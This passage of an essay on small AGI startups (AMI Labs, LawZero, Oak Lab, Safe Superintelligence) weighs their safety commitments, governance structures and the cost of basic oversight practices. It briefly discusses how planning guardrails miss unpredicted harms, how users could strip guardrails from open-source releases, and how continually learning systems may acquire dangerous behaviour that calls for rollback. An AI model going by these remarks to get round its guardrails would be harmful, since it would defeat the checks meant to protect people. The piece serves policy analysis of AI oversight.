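LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs the next month. By March 2026 it had raised $1.03 billion (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). He dislikes the term AGI because he considers human intelligence quite specialised. For years he has dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity, but he thinks current language models are hard to control. In a talk he gave while still at Meta, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" rather than through fine-tuning, the extra training used to shape chatbots' behaviour.

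AMI Labs' home page, *Real World. Real Intelligence*, outlines how an AI system might plan its actions within guardrails. A "world model" turns camera images or other sensor data into an abstract description of the situation, leaving out unpredictable details. The model then predicts how each action the system might take would change that description. The system can then compare sequences of actions, discard any whose predicted results violate a guardrail, and carry out the best of the rest.

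Guardrails have an advantage over training a chatbot to refuse bad requests, because they check every plan. But they can catch only the harms that the model predicts. A hospital robot with a guardrail against hitting people may still hit a child who runs out of a side room, if its model left out the door. Someone also has to write guardrails that cover everything people care about, which is much the same problem as finding Carmack's master reward. AMI also plans to publish open-source work, and if that includes complete systems, users will be able to remove the guardrails.

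A design principle is also different from a commitment. LeCun said his systems would be "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than language models, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. AMI could support this claim by naming a test on which it expects its systems to beat language models. The company hopes to work in healthcare and industrial control, where customers and regulators will probably demand such evidence anyway.

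The encyclopedia entry *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* lists AMI as a French SASU, a company with a single shareholder, so its many investors presumably own shares in a parent company. A promise by one company may not bind the other.

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero to build Scientist AI, a system meant to understand and evaluate things without pursuing goals of its own (RBC, a Canadian bank, describes the project in a podcast). If the design works, LawZero will have given up the most profitable use of AI, which is acting on people's behalf. But somebody could still turn Scientist AI into an agent by connecting it to a tool like OpenClaw.

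LawZero is a nonprofit, although The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reports that it resembles a startup in its prominent backers and its wish to grow quickly. A nonprofit has no shareholders to demand a faster launch, and public authorities can usually step in if its directors abandon its purpose. OpenAI also started as a nonprofit and later built a large business, but it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware before restructuring that business in 2025.

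### What ten people can promise

A company of ten people can't copy a large lab's safety framework, but it can follow simple rules that suit any AGI founder. Under these rules, a second person must approve copies of the code, the company saves versions of the system, and someone has the power to stop an experiment. The company also publishes a report every six months and has outsiders test the system once it passes a stated level.

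If the ten employees each work 220 days a year, the company has 2,200 working days. At a rough guess, the rule about copies would take ten of those days, keeping and labelling old versions of the system would take 15, and the two public reports would take another ten. If the company also hired two researchers for three weeks of testing, it would pay for 30 days of their time and spend perhaps ten days helping them. Including the researchers' time, the total is 75 days, or about 3.4% of the company's working year. Most small companies could skip the outside testing in the early years.

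Companies like Oak Lab need a further rule for systems that keep learning after release, because these systems will soon differ from the versions tested beforehand. The company could save a copy of the system every week, retest a sample of those copies, and restore an earlier one if the system has learned dangerous behavior. A trillion parameters take up about two terabytes at two bytes each, so a year of weekly copies would fit on a few thousand dollars' worth of hard drives. If a thousand customers each have a version that learns different things, the bill rises to a few million dollars, and the company would have to save only some of the copies.

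Keeping records for investigators would also make Oak Lab's design less elegant. An engineer who wants to know why a system changed will usually look at what it had just experienced, but Oak Lab's methods are supposed to work without storing that. Storing even a day's experience would use memory and power that the company hopes to save. Customers might object to the recording, with good reason if the system works in their homes.

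Founders' commitments can be hard to enforce. In Delaware, where many American startups register, a founder can form a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. But in a private company, generally only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue the directors for neglecting that purpose, so members of the public put at risk by the company's work can't.

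A founder who wants outsiders to have real power could give a university or a safety organisation a special share that carries a veto over changes to the safety rules but no right to profits. Some investors would pay less for a company with such a share. The veto should also cover a sale, because otherwise a buyer would get the technology without being bound by the safety rules.

Investors could do much of this themselves. Sequoia invested in both Keen and Safe Superintelligence, and Nvidia has backed Safe Superintelligence and AMI, so a standard safety clause from either firm would apply to several founders. An investor would lose little by asking for the clause at the start, when a founder needs the money, but it might hesitate to enforce it against a company about to succeed.

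### Before there is anything to test

A founder can reasonably object that a company without a capable system has nothing to write a policy about. Any tests it specified would be guesses, and it might copy a large lab's document without anyone on the team thinking it through. Courts may also hold a company to promises it later regrets. A laboratory as young as Oak Lab is hardly at fault for lacking a detailed testing policy.

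This excuse doesn't justify putting off rules that would suit any design, or declining to say at what point a proper policy will be due. Sutskever told Patel he expected AI companies to become "much more paranoid" once their systems felt powerful. If he is right, founders who wait will write their rules when they are most alarmed and have the most to lose by stopping. A secretive company has a further problem, because its staff may for a while be the only people who have felt that alarm.

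The companies deserve different verdicts. Keen's Atari robot is harmless, and the company's lack of a safety framework matters less than the fact that Carmack, four years after founding it, still hasn't defined the stage at which he would want one. Oak Lab has had less time to write a policy, but its founder's opposition to control gives outsiders less reason to expect one. AMI has promised controllable systems and has the money to let somebody check whether they are controllable.

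Safe Superintelligence has the weakest excuse. It had raised $7 billion before Nvidia invested, and 智东西 counted 33 people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn, or more than $200 million per person. It is small only in headcount. Without revenue, it would also escape the stricter duties in California and New York. The company promises to keep its safety ahead of its capabilities, so it presumably has a way to compare them, which it could publish now.
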